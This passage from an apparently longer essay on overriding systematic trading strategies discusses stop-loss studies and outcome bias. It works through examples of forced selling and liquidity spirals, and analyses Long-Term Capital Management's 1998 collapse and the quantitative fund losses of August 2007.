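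Trading costs matter a great deal for rules that trade often. *Dynamic trading and behavioral finance* (Remorov, 2016), a doctoral thesis supervised by Lo, applied stop-losses to a large sample of individual US stocks. Tight rules tended to do worse than holding because they traded too much, although stocks with sufficiently persistent returns could be exceptions. Some rules reduced the risk of large losses, but not substantially.

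In *Stop the Losses!*, Jeon and Masturzo (2025), of the asset manager Research Affiliates, tested stop-loss rules on systematic strategies in simulations over 25 years of data. One strategy combined 12 sub-portfolios of shares, bonds, commodities and currencies, built from signals such as cheapness. After a loss, the rule closed all or half of a sub-portfolio at the next day's closing price. After costs, no setting improved the strategy's return or its Sharpe ratio, which was 0.93 without stops. The tightest stops that closed a whole sub-portfolio made the ratio negative. Looser stops that closed only half reduced performance only slightly and made the worst drawdown smaller.

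This pattern resembles insurance, as in the worked example. If no lender or client will close the fund, accepting a lower average return brings little except smoother returns. If a deep drawdown would end the fund, a small reduction in average return may be worth accepting. The benefit also varies between crises. In Jeon and Masturzo's trend-following strategy, stops would have helped in March 2020 but roughly broken even in April 2025, when they missed much of the rebound.

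### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Suppose the manager in the example knows that p is 0.7 and pays $3 million to halve the portfolio. This is the right decision because p is below the threshold of 0.8. Seven times out of ten, prices rebound and the fund ends with $87 million instead of $105 million, so the cut looks like an $18 million mistake. In the other three cases, the fund survives with $57 million instead of closing with $45 million, and the cut is worth $72 million, counting the value of survival. The average gain from cutting is 0.3 × 72 − 0.7 × 18, or $9 million.

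People tend to judge the quality of a decision partly by its result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients but would relieve the patient's pain and add five years to his life expectancy. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and again found that outcomes influenced the ratings.

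Baron and Hershey also used gambles for money, which more closely resemble a missed rebound. Their subjects thought less of a choice when the rejected option turned out well. A manager who sells before a recovery can see exactly how much the rejected option would have earned. A manager who sells before a collapse also learns what loss the sale avoided, but if the fund survives at $57 million, the manager still has to explain a large loss.

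Outcomes can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that a result may reveal something about what the decision maker knew, and that a series of similar decisions can improve estimates of the probabilities. If a manager made twenty cuts in comparable conditions and prices rebounded after every one, the belief that p was 0.7 would be hard to defend. But crises are too rare and varied to give most funds such a series.

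Any estimate of how a fund would have done by holding its positions also has to account for its lenders. If a portfolio falls 10 percent on Wednesday and gains 12 percent on Friday, a fund leveraged 8:1 loses 80 percent of its capital on Wednesday. Its lenders would probably sell the positions before Friday, so the fund would miss the gain that would have recovered its loss.

### When many funds cut together

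In the example so far, the 5 percent move doesn't depend on what the fund does. In a crisis, other funds with the same positions may cause part of the move by selling. Suppose there are ten identical funds, and each sale of $300 million moves prices by 0.5 percent against anyone still holding those positions. If nine funds sell half their positions, the tenth loses 4.5 percent of $600 million, or $27 million. Its capital falls to $48 million and its lenders close it, even if prices recover the next day. Each fund therefore has a reason to sell before the others, even if it expects a rebound.

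*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) shows how investors' withdrawals can cause selling of this kind. In its model, specialist funds buy an asset they know is underpriced, using money from investors who don't understand the trade. In one example, with the paper's figures multiplied by 100, the asset is worth $100, but pessimistic traders would push its price to $70 without the funds. The funds invest all $20 of their capital, which raises the price to $90. The pessimism then deepens, and the price would be $60 without the funds.

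Investors see only that the funds have lost money and cannot tell bad luck from lack of skill, so they withdraw another 20 cents for every dollar of losses. The funds have to sell some of the asset, and the price ends at about $76. It would have been $80 if the funds had still had their original $20. Someone who bought at $76 would make 31 percent when the price returned to $100, compared with 11 percent for someone who bought at $90. So the funds are selling when the expected return is highest.

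These sales are forced, but Shleifer and Vishny expect managers to make similar ones voluntarily. A manager may sell for fear that another loss would bring much larger withdrawals. A boss who is unsure of a subordinate's ability may close the subordinate's losing position before anyone knows whether it was a good one. The head of a systematic fund can have the same doubt about a model. The funds in Shleifer and Vishny's formal model know that the price will recover, but a real manager has to infer from limited data whether the strategy still works.

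Lenders can react even faster than investors. In *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe two feedback loops they call liquidity spirals. In the loss spiral, falling prices reduce traders' capital, so the traders sell, and prices fall further. In the margin spiral, lenders respond to larger price swings by demanding more margin, which also forces traders to sell.

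The fund in the example faces a margin requirement of 12.5 percent, since $75 million of capital supports $600 million of positions. If all the positions are long, a 1 percent loss reduces them to $594 million and the capital to $69 million, which supports only $552 million, so the fund must close $42 million of positions. If lenders also raise the margin requirement to 15 percent, the same capital supports only $460 million, and the fund must close $134 million. Margin requirements can rise much more. Brunnermeier and Pedersen report that the requirement on a futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000 in October 1987.

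The loss spiral and the margin spiral together push prices down by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose only one spiral operates, and an initial price fall of 1 percent forces sales that push prices down another 0.3 percent, which forces sales that push them down a further 0.09 percent, and so on. The total fall is 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 percent. If both spirals operate and each feeds back 0.3, the total is 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 percent. Each spiral alone would add about 0.4 percentage points to the initial fall, but together they add 1.5.

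Lenders make this worse when they can't tell whether a price fell because of bad news or forced selling. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, a lender who knew that a price fall was temporary could safely ask for less margin, because the likely rebound would protect the loan. A lender who doesn't know this sees greater volatility and asks for more margin. A small loss of traders' capital can then push a market from normal trading into a slump. In one example, an asset worth 120 can trade at either 120 or about 94, but after traders lose some capital, only a low price is possible.

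If other funds are still selling, further losses are more likely, which favours cutting positions. But selling into the same market also costs more, which favours holding. Once the forced selling ends, prices may recover, so the better choice could change within a day.

### What a rule could do beforehand

A fund could code much of this decision in advance. It knows its own capital and its lenders' limits, and it can estimate selling costs from past trades. A program could calculate each day how large a loss would force the fund to close, and reduce positions whenever the margin of safety became too small. The fund could also back-test this rule, which it can't do with an override.

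A coded rule also specifies when to reinvest. Kaminski and Lo designed theirs partly to counter people's tendency to take more risk as losses mount and to hesitate to reinvest after a painful loss. A manager who overrides a model to halve the portfolio must also decide when to restore it, perhaps while clients are still asking about the cut.

Traders can get some protection before any loss by keeping a buffer of spare capital. Brunnermeier and Pedersen find that traders do best to keep one, because lenders' limits matter even before traders reach them. In Shleifer and Vishny's example, the funds hold back about $2.60 of their $20 if the chance of deeper pessimism is 50 percent. Keeping a buffer means giving up some profit in ordinary times, but it reduces the need to sell when everyone else is selling.

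Even if funds code position cuts into their trading programs, one program's sales can trigger another's when many funds hold similar positions and have similar limits. Khandani and Lo suggest that the first losses of August 2007 set off stop-loss and deleveraging policies at other funds in this way.

Jeon and Masturzo observe that most systematic strategies let managers override them in some cases because nobody can anticipate every scenario. They cite the London Metal Exchange's closure of nickel trading in 2022. A program that responds to a loss by selling nickel can't do so when the exchange has stopped trading it.

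A person may also learn that a competitor is liquidating or that a lender is about to raise margins, which may improve the estimate of p, although the manager still has to judge how long the selling will last. Managers can also change the fund's situation without trading. Some hedge funds' contracts let them limit or suspend withdrawals, and they can negotiate with lenders. If the manager in the example persuaded the lenders to lower their limit from $50 million to $45 million, the fund could hold its full portfolio and survive a 5 percent loss. With selling costs of $3 million, halving would then be worthwhile only if p were below 0.4 instead of 0.8.

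## Long-Term Capital Management in 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund in Greenwich, Connecticut, that lost more than 90 percent of its capital in 1998. John Meriwether, who had built a very profitable bond-trading group at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, ran it with partners including the Nobel laureates Robert Merton and Myron Scholes. The partners chose the trades themselves and needed nobody's permission to cut them, though people often cite the fund's failure as a warning about trusting models. By late August, the partners could find almost no buyers.

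### A bet that two prices would converge

LTCM mostly looked for two similar securities with different prices, bought the cheaper one and shorted the more expensive one. *How Salesmanship and Brainpower Failed to Save Long-Term Capital* (Siconolfi, Raghavan and Pacelle, 1998), a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes one such trade. In 1994, the fund bought $2 billion of US Treasury bonds with 29½ years left and shorted $2 billion of 30-year bonds. The two are almost the same investment, but buyers pay a little extra for the newest bond because it is easier to trade. It loses that advantage when the government issues a newer one, so the two prices should converge.

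In a made-up example, the fund buys the older bond at $98.75 and shorts the newer one at $100. If interest rates fall and both bonds rise to $105, the fund makes $6.25 on the older bond and loses $5 on the newer one. If rates rise and both bonds fall to $95, it loses $3.75 on the older bond and makes $5 on the newer one. Either way it earns $1.25. If the older bond instead drops to $97.50 while the newer one stays at $100, the gap has doubled and the fund has lost $1.25.

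LTCM earned only about 1.25 percent on the trade in six months, but on a $2 billion position that came to $25 million, and the fund had tied up just $12 million of its own capital. This leverage also made the trade fragile. If the gap had first widened by half, LTCM would have lost about $12 million, all of the capital behind the trade, even though the prices were still going to converge. To collect the profit, it needed spare cash and patient lenders and investors. This was partly why Meriwether made investors leave their money in the fund for at least three years.

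The fund as a whole was less leveraged than this one trade. *Arbitrage*, a 2006 book chapter by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, cites figures from André Perold's Harvard Business School case on LTCM. In August 1997, the fund had $126 billion of assets and $6.7 billion of capital. Its ratio of assets to capital ranged from 14:1 to 31:1 between June 1994 and December 1997. This ratio is only a rough measure of risk because it leaves out most of the exposure from derivatives.

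At the end of 1997, the partners returned about $2.7 billion to investors but apparently kept the positions. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report to Congress by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, gives the fund's capital at several dates. The last column divides the roughly $125 billion of assets that LTCM held in August 1998 by each figure.

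| Date | Capital | Assets per dollar of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1997, before the payout | $7.5 billion | $17 |
| 1 January 1998 | $4.8 billion | $26 |
| 31 July 1998 | $4.1 billion | $30 |
| 31 August 1998 | $2.3 billion | $54 |

Losses caused the later increases, but the first resulted from a decision by the partners. According to Siconolfi and colleagues, the partners worried about how their high fees would look when good trades were scarce.

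### Whether anyone could override a model

MacKenzie, who interviewed several of the partners and some of their rivals, describes LTCM's models as "a guide to strategy rather than a determinant of it." Before entering a trade on a price gap, Meriwether wanted to know who held the bonds, why the gap was there and whether the fund could keep borrowing the bonds it had shorted. Eric Rosenfeld, another partner, recalled pricing options at Salomon with much simpler models than those in his academic work, and he didn't think the difference mattered.

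The partners also adjusted the risk model, which estimated how much the whole portfolio might lose. Past correlations between positions were typically 0.1 or lower, but the partners used about 0.3. With safety margins like this, the model predicted that the fund's value would fluctuate by 14.5 percent a year. The actual figure before the crisis was 11 percent.

An override requires a model whose output the fund normally trades. LTCM had no such model, so it was not strictly a systematic fund, and a decision to sell in August 1998 would have been ordinary management. The safety margins were closer to an overlay, because they were a standing human adjustment to the model's estimates.

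Some large positions depended more on judgment than others. LTCM bought the Norwegian krone against the German mark, bet that German interest rates would rise, and bought shares in companies that were about to be taken over. Siconolfi and colleagues report that Scholes questioned the first two, arguing that the krone trade had no particular date by which the prices were likely to converge. In *Too Interconnected to Fail?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond article, Slivinski also writes that Scholes warned that the fund had no "informational advantage" in the krone and should keep to what its models handled well. An LTCM spokesman denied that Scholes had objected to either trade.

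MacKenzie attributes about two-thirds of the fund's losses to two other groups of trades, which relied more on models and historical patterns than these bets did. In one group, the fund bet that swap spreads would narrow in the United States and Britain. A swap exchanges fixed interest payments for variable ones, and the spread is the difference between the swap's fixed rate and the yield on a similar government bond.

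The other was the sale of five-year options on stock indices. Options cost more when buyers expect larger price swings, and in 1997 the price of these options implied that the S&P 500 would fluctuate by at least 20 percent a year. For several years the actual figure had been 10 to 13 percent. LTCM sold the options and hedged them, expecting to profit if the market fluctuated less than the option prices implied.

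### What the partners sold and what they kept

Meriwether had learned from experience to buy when others were selling in a panic. *John Meriwether by the numbers* (Muehring, 1996), a profile in *Institutional Investor*, describes how Meriwether's boss at Salomon wanted to cut positions in late 1978 amid heavy selling of futures. Meriwether argued that a handful of traders were selling in distress and that Salomon should buy more. The bank made a substantial profit. Market sources told Muehring that LTCM did much the same in 1995, when it enlarged a trade financed in yen after a sudden move had wiped out other firms' gains.

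In June 1998, LTCM lost 10.1 percent, its worst month up to then. The partners reduced their positions in emerging markets and sold easily traded assets such as bond futures. But Meriwether told an executive at the Swiss bank UBS that the fund was also adding to its core bond trades. This was probably the partners' last chance to make a large cut at tolerable prices, but they changed the mix of the portfolio instead.

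On 17 August, Russia defaulted on some of its debt and devalued the rouble. MacKenzie describes LTCM's Russian losses as modest, though Slivinski writes that the fund held a large number of Russian bonds. The greater damage came when investors everywhere rushed into the safest and most easily traded securities, which LTCM had often shorted. On Friday 21 August, the fund lost $550 million. Siconolfi and colleagues report that it had lost $150 million on a single takeover bet by 11 a.m. that day.

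The partners met that Sunday, and colleagues in London and Tokyo reported that their markets had no buyers. Rosenfeld offered the investor Warren Buffett some of the takeover positions at very low prices, but Buffett suggested trying a Wall Street firm instead. From then on, the partners put much of their effort into raising money. They asked the broker Merrill Lynch for $300 million to $500 million and George Soros's firm for $500 million, but both declined.

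LTCM lost 44 percent of its capital in August but did not yet have to sell. According to Perold's figures, it still had about $4 billion of working capital, including a largely unused $900 million credit line, and needed only $2.1 billion to finance its positions. The partners also had good reason to keep their trades, as their position in the oil group Royal Dutch/Shell shows. Two companies, Royal Dutch and Shell, split the group's income in a fixed ratio, yet in 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8 percent more than the equivalent Shell shares. LTCM shorted Royal Dutch and bought Shell, expecting a change in British tax law to shrink the premium. During the crisis, the premium at times exceeded 17 percent.

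For every $100 of Shell, the fund had shorted about $108 of Royal Dutch, which now cost $117 to buy back. Closing the trade would turn a $9 paper loss into a real one and give up the $17 the fund would gain if the premium disappeared. Nothing had weakened the original argument for the trade. In a letter to investors on 2 September, Meriwether called the opportunities among the best LTCM had ever seen and asked for more money. The premium did not disappear until the spring of 2001.

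### Why waiting failed too

The partners could not reduce the portfolio much in September. LTCM had nearly four times the assets of the next largest hedge fund reporting to US futures regulators, and it held well over a tenth of all open contracts in a few futures markets. The President's Working Group notes that LTCM had substantial difficulty cutting its risk even though it wasn't trying to cut every position at once. MacKenzie quotes a manager at another hedge fund who recalled dealers refusing to answer the phone or quoting ridiculous prices.

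Other traders' knowledge of LTCM's positions made matters worse. Merton recalled that Meriwether's letter was on the internet within five minutes. That day, the price of hurricane bonds, which pay investors for taking on insurers' storm risk, fell by 20 percent. Hurricanes had not become more likely, but LTCM was known to own some of the bonds. To close its short positions in Treasury futures, LTCM had to buy through its broker, Bear Stearns. MacKenzie cites Cai's (2003) study of trading records, which found that market makers tended to buy a minute or two before Bear Stearns did.

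Holding positions also cost money. LTCM and the banks on the other side of its trades regularly exchanged collateral based on the current value of each contract. With so few trades, a bank could choose from a wide range of plausible prices, and a bank that feared LTCM's failure had reason to choose the one that brought in the most collateral. For example, if a bank that had bought options from LTCM valued them as though the market would swing by 40 percent a year instead of 30, LTCM had to hand over more cash, which the bank could keep if the fund went bankrupt. LTCM could dispute the valuation, but under the contracts, disputes went to three other dealers, who also expected the fund to fail.

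Unfavourable valuations of index options cost LTCM about $1 billion, nearly half of its September losses. A fund can usually avoid the cost of selling by waiting, but LTCM lost cash while it waited because its creditors could mark down positions it had not tried to sell and call for more collateral. These calls resemble the margin spiral that Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe, except that the lenders' fears were about one borrower.

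### The banks take control

In *Inside Long Term Capital*, an episode of the podcast Risk of Ruin, Rosenfeld recalled that Bear Stearns had warned the fund's partners it would cut off their access to positions and cash after Wednesday 23 September. That day, Buffett and two co-bidders offered to buy the portfolio. Buffett had earlier insisted that Goldman Sachs run it instead of Meriwether's team. Meriwether turned down the offer, saying he could not get his investors' approval in time.

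Fourteen banks and securities firms then agreed to invest about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90 percent of the fund and control of its operations. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks but put in no money. The previous owners kept a stake worth about $400 million, after LTCM had lost roughly $4.4 billion since January.

The new owners oversaw all trading and could veto the partners' decisions. Many traders feared that they would order an immediate sale, which they had the power to do, but they sold gradually and finished by December 1999. By mid-November 1998, the fund had made $100 million, about 2.5 percent of its new capital of $4 billion.

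That early profit supports the partners' view that many of their trades were still good, but it doesn't show that they could have kept those trades without the banks' money. The banks had raised the fund's capital tenfold, which gave its creditors much less reason to fear a default. The banks didn't wait for every trade to pay off either. They finished selling more than a year before the Royal Dutch premium disappeared.

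### Too much faith in models

Executives of Renaissance Technologies told the US Senate in 2014 that LTCM had trusted its models too much. The President's Working Group concluded that the models had underestimated both the fund's risk and the effect of its own positions on markets. *LTCM Speaks* (Kolman, 2007) reports that the partners admitted at private meetings that they had badly misjudged market dynamics and volatility. *LTCM had 'too much risk to be sustainable' says Myron Scholes*, an article on Risk.net, presents the collapse as a warning against relying too heavily on classical portfolio theory.

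Correlation was one of the errors. LTCM had 13 major positions that summer. If 13 positions are the same size and equally volatile, the volatility of the whole portfolio is

v × √((1 + 12c)/13)

where v is the volatility of each position and c is the correlation between any two. With a correlation of 0.1, the portfolio is 41 percent as volatile as a single position. At the partners' more cautious 0.3, the figure is 59 percent. During the crisis, correlations rose to around 0.7, which makes it 85 percent.

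The correct correlation would therefore have raised the model's prediction from 14.5 percent a year to about 21 percent, or 6 percent a month. LTCM lost 44 percent in August. Its higher leverage in 1998 explains some of the difference, but individual prices must also have moved much further than the partners had allowed for.

Jorion (1999), in *Risk Management Lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, argues that a fund gets a biased estimate of its risk if it uses the same historical volatilities and correlations to choose positions and to measure their risk. Suppose ten trades all have a true volatility of 10 percent, but by chance five had a volatility of 8 percent in the historical data and five had 12 percent. An optimizer will favour the first five, and the fund will base its risk estimate on 8 percent instead of 10. The more closely the fund follows the data, the more it concentrates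 on trades whose risk the data understate.

The partners used their own judgment as well as their models. They had tested the portfolio against events such as a stock-market crash and an Italian default, and had set aside cash in case lenders suddenly demanded more margin, but they wrongly believed that these precautions were enough.

### Imitation and forced selling

MacKenzie argues that other traders had copied LTCM so widely that they collectively held much of its portfolio. Some guessed its trades from the part they could see, while others found the same opportunities themselves. When some of them sold, prices moved against the rest. Dunbar likewise argues in *A $4.5bn hole in the hedge* that LTCM and a few investment banks were the only participants in markets the models treated as having thousands.

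Nervous managers ordered some of the first sales. On 7 July, Salomon's new owner announced that it was closing the bank's US bond-arbitrage desk, which had lost about $200 million that year. Costas Kaplanis, Salomon's head of global arbitrage, advised against selling the desk's positions quickly. The bank gave the job of selling them to another desk that was not accountable for the losses. The managers of a large British bank later abandoned a bet on UK swap spreads because they disliked its daily swings, although Kaplanis thought anyone who held it to maturity would probably make money. Other firms sold because they had reached internal risk limits or feared withdrawals.

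To test this explanation, MacKenzie compares markets in which LTCM and its imitators had different positions. If investors had simply been fleeing to safety, swap spreads should have widened by similar amounts everywhere. These are the average spreads he reports, in percentage points:

| Country | Effect of a wider spread on LTCM | June–July 1998 | September 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Loss | 0.41 | 0.64 |
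| Britain | Loss | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Japan | Roughly neutral | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| France | Gain | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Spreads widened much more in the two countries where LTCM was betting against widening. Index option prices follow the same pattern, rising less in Japan, where the fund had not sold any. MacKenzie found usable data for nine of the 13 major positions, and all nine fit his explanation. He also points out that investors fled to safety again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. By then far less money was in these trades, and the smaller fund that Meriwether had started after LTCM roughly broke even that month.

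The evidence may be biased, because the price data came from Meriwether's new firm and blaming other people's selling suits the former partners who gave interviews. MacKenzie also acknowledges that the prices do not show whether the sales came from imitators or from traders getting out of assets they thought LTCM owned. Still, a general fear of risk does not easily explain the differences between countries. The two explanations are compatible, because estimates based on past prices could not show how the market would behave once so many firms held the same trades.

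### Whether an earlier cut would have saved the fund

If the main mistake was trusting the models, the remedy was less leverage from the start. If the partners had halved every position at the end of July, when the fund had $4.1 billion, it would have gone on to lose about $1.85 billion instead of about $3.7 billion. That would have left $2.25 billion, minus the cost of selling. The same cut at the end of August would have left only about $1.35 billion, and selling had become far more expensive by then. If the partners had instead kept the $2.7 billion they returned in 1997, the fund would have had about $3.1 billion left after the same losses on the same positions, without selling anything.

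These sums are right only if everyone else would have behaved the same way, which is doubtful if imitation was the cause. In 1997, when other firms were still entering the same trades, LTCM could probably have sold to them at good prices. After Salomon began selling in July 1998, a large cut by LTCM would have pushed prices down sooner and might have set off the same cascade. But with smaller positions or more capital, LTCM would have given the banks less reason to expect a default, and might have avoided much of the $1 billion it lost through their valuations of index options.

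An early cut would also have required someone to see the danger in time. The models did not measure how many firms held the same trades, but the partners had some idea. They knew that other firms' involvement would make their positions move together more, and Rosenfeld told MacKenzie that good trades had become much scarcer as competitors arrived. In 1997, the partners responded to the shortage by returning capital to investors while keeping their positions, which raised the fund's leverage by more than half.

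## The quantitative fund losses of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, many quantitative stock funds lost money on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, although US share indices rose on the first two of those days. Prices reversed on Friday, and funds that still held their positions recovered most of their losses. Managers who had cut their positions on Wednesday or Thursday missed at least part of that recovery.

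LTCM's partners had let their leverage rise when good trades became scarce, and quantitative stock funds faced similar pressure to raise theirs over the following decade. Khandani and Lo calculate that their rule of buying the previous day's losing stocks and shorting the winners earned an average of 0.57 percent a day in 1998, but only 0.13 percent in the first eight months of 2007. A fund would have needed leverage of almost 9:1 in 2007 to match the return it could have earned at 2:1 in 1998. One chief investment officer interviewed by Fabozzi and colleagues complained that firms had leveraged their strategies "up to the eyeballs."

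### How one fund's sales hurt another

Khandani and Lo explain the losses with a hypothetical, deliberately pointless strategy that buys every US stock with an odd identification number and shorts every stock with an even one. Suppose several funds follow it, each with $100 million of long positions, $100 million of short positions and $25 million of capital, and one of them has to close. Its sales push the odd-numbered stocks down 2 percent, and its purchases to return borrowed shares push the even-numbered ones up 2 percent.

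Each surviving fund loses $2 million on each side, a total of 16 percent of its capital. An index fund that owns equal amounts of both kinds of stock loses nothing. No company has announced any news. The surviving funds' losses depend only on how much of the closing fund's portfolio they also hold, not on whether the strategy was a good one.

The overlap between quantitative funds was large in 2007. Bookstaber (2007), in *This Is the End*, points out that many of the big funds had common origins (AQR's founders came from Goldman Sachs, and Tykhe Capital's from the hedge-fund firm D. E. Shaw) and that there are only so many ways to measure momentum. Many firms also bought their risk models from the same few suppliers. *Quant Meltdown 10 Years Later* (2018), a retrospective by the asset manager PanAgora, adds that shared inputs and similar methods of portfolio construction produced similar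 portfolios, even if firms' forecasts were not very similar.

Diversifying across strategies gave little protection. In *The Black Swan in Quantitative Equity*, Kane and Enos (2008) compare their own portfolio with a rough simulation of a faster strategy that bets on three-day reversals. The correlation between the two was 18 percent from January to July 2007 and 84 percent in the first half of August.

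### The simulated week

Khandani and Lo used their simple rule as a stand-in for the funds' records, which they could not see. They applied it to about 3,700 US common stocks priced between $5 and $2,000. For each day, they built a new portfolio from the previous day's returns, multiplied each position by the stock's return that day, and added up the results. They divided this profit or loss by the capital required under Regulation T to get the return at 2:1 leverage, which they call unleveraged. They multiplied that return by four to get the return at 8:1.

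They chose 8:1 because that was roughly the leverage a fund would have needed in 2006 to match the strategy's 1998 return. These are Khandani and Lo's results for the week, next to the S&P 500:

| Date | S&P 500 | Strategy at 2:1 | Strategy at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 August | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
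| Thursday 9 August | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Before leverage, the three losses add up to 6.85 percent. That is 7.6 standard deviations based on the strategy's 2006 volatility, a loss that would practically never happen if returns were normally distributed. David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row." Khandani and Lo reply that such figures are mainly signs of a mistake in the estimate of volatility.

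### Who sold first

Khandani and Lo infer from these returns that somebody was rapidly closing one or more large market-neutral portfolios. Their rule loses money when the previous day's price moves continue, and a big liquidation makes them continue because it takes more than a day. Share indices in the United States and abroad rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so the seller was probably not an ordinary fund with mostly long positions. The worst losses came in some of the groups of medium-sized companies, whose shares offer such strategies reasonable profits and are still easy enough to trade. Friday's rebound suggests that the liquidation had pushed prices away from levels that investors still considered right.

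The seller's identity and motive are guesswork. Khandani and Lo think the seller was most likely a bank's trading desk or a fund with several strategies, which had lost money on subprime mortgages and sold shares because they were easy to sell. If a lender demanded the cash, this was a forced sale. But they also think several quantitative managers may have decided at the start of August to reduce leverage as a precaution, without realising how many others held the same stocks. In that case, overrides may have started the episode.

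Khandani and Lo also infer the second wave of selling. They believe that most of the affected funds cut their positions before trading opened on Thursday, which they call "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous." Kane and Enos similarly explain that a 10 percent cut is modest for one fund but causes heavy losses for all of them when every fund makes it at once.

In 2008, Khandani and Lo returned to the question with records of about 805 million trades in S&P 1500 stocks between July and September 2007. They built five portfolios from well-known signals, three based on value and two on momentum, and tracked them every five minutes. They also ran a five-minute version of their original rule, which imitates a market maker by buying stocks that have just fallen and shorting those that have just risen.

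The new data showed that the trouble began earlier. The three cheapness portfolios had been declining since early July. Khandani and Lo identify a short burst of liquidation on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the opening until about 1 p.m. The daily simulation had missed the second burst because it made a small profit that day. A Financial Times article, *Goldman Sachs’ lessons from the ‘quant quake’* (Wigglesworth, 2017), supports the 6 August date, describing losses mounting at Goldman's quantitative unit as soon as US markets opened that day.

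Khandani and Lo suspect that Wednesday was so much worse than Tuesday because fast-trading hedge funds withdrew after losing money on Monday and Tuesday. These funds had been acting as market makers but had no obligation to continue. Their withdrawal would have left the remaining sellers with fewer firms to trade with, so their sales would have moved prices further. The trading records are consistent with this explanation. The imitation market maker earned an average of about 0.05 percent on each five-minute trade on 1 August but lost about 0.19 percent on 8 August.

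This would make the market makers' withdrawal a second kind of intervention that worsened the losses, though programs may have done some of the withdrawing under preset limits. Khandani and Lo present all of this as conjecture. They also retract a remark in their first paper that some professionals already knew what had happened, and now think that even the firms directly involved may not have understood the wider picture.

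### Three choices on Thursday evening

Suppose a fund starts Monday with $100 of capital, follows the simulated strategy, and resets its positions to eight times its capital every evening. By the close on Thursday it has $76.40. The manager can then keep following the model, halve the positions, or sell everything. The last column shows the outcome if the selling had continued and Friday had repeated Thursday's loss.

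| Choice after Thursday's close | Capital on Friday evening | If Friday had repeated Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Keep following the model | $94.50 | $67.70 |
| Halve the positions | $85.40 | $72.00 |
| Sell everything | $76.40 | $76.40 |

Selling everything turned a loss of under 6 percent into one of almost 24 percent. At 2:1 leverage, the choice mattered much less. The fund would have ended the week with $99.30 if it kept following the model, $96.50 if it halved its positions and $93.80 if it sold everything.

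On Thursday evening the manager could not know which column would apply. With only those two possibilities, keeping the positions offered higher expected capital if the chance of a rebound was more than about one in three. A risk that lenders would close the fund after another loss would have raised that threshold.

The day of the cut mattered as much as its size. Selling everything on Wednesday evening would have left a manager with $86.30, slightly more than waiting until Thursday and selling only half. Selling half on Wednesday and holding the rest would have left $91.00. Restoring the positions in full on Thursday evening would have raised that to $100.60, a small profit for the week, but the manager would have had to reverse the decision when losses were at their worst.

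Even the fund that keeps following the model sells, because it resets its leverage to 8:1 every evening. Its positions shrink with its capital, from $800 at the start of the week to about $611 on Thursday evening. If a rule requires these sales, they count as coded risk reduction. A fund that kept its positions at $800 throughout would have finished with $98.30 in capital, but its leverage would have reached 10.7:1 on Thursday evening. A lender with a limit of 8:1 would have forced it to close about a quarter of the portfolio before the rebound.

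### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation ignores trading costs, limits on short selling and the effect of the fund's own orders on prices. Trading costs would have lowered the result of every choice, but not equally. The strategy replaces most of its portfolio each day, so a fund that continues pays both to close its positions and to open new ones, while a fund that sells pays only to close them. On the other hand, the table assumes that the manager could sell at Thursday's closing prices, but a large fund's sales would have pushed those prices further down.

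Liquidity had already deteriorated before the August losses. Khandani and Lo estimate that on 26 July, a trade worth $5,000 moved a share's price as much as one worth about $353,000 had on 2 July.

The simulated fund uses only the previous day's returns and trades only US shares. Real funds also used measures of value and earnings, held many positions for longer and often traded abroad. Among Khandani and Lo's five portfolios, the one based on price momentum would have lost about 31 percent on Wednesday 8 and Thursday 9 August at 8:1 leverage. By Monday 13 August, all five portfolios, measured without leverage, were within 2 percent of their value on the morning of 8 August. A fund that had reduced its leverage as prices moved against it could not recover all of its losses when they rebounded, because it then held a smaller portfolio.

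The simulation's biggest omission is how prices would have changed if other funds had acted differently, because its prices already reflect the cuts that real funds made. Thursday's loss might have been much smaller if every fund had kept its positions on Wednesday night, and Friday's rebound might not have happened if more funds had sold on Thursday night. The comparison therefore applies only to one small fund deciding alone and does not show what would have happened under a general ban on overrides.

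### What the firms did

Most public information about individual funds is about their losses. Khandani and Lo quote Wall Street Journal reports of losses at Goldman Sachs, Highbridge Capital Management and Tykhe. The figure for AQR comes from a press column reposted as *markets quake and neutral strategy* (2007), and the figure for Kane and Enos's portfolio from their own paper.

| Fund | Reported loss | Period |
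|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs Global Equity Opportunities | More than 30% | Week of 6 August |
| Tykhe Capital's largest hedge fund | About 20% | August, up to about the 9th |
| Highbridge Statistical Opportunities | 18% | August, up to the 8th |
| AQR's flagship fund | 13% | August, before trading on the 10th |
| Kane and Enos's portfolio | About 4% a day | 8 and 9 August |
| Highbridge Statistical Market Neutral | 5.2% | August, up to the 8th |

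Renaissance Technologies told investors that a key fund was down 8.7 percent so far that month. A press column identified the fund as Medallion, but the Wall Street Journal report did not name it.

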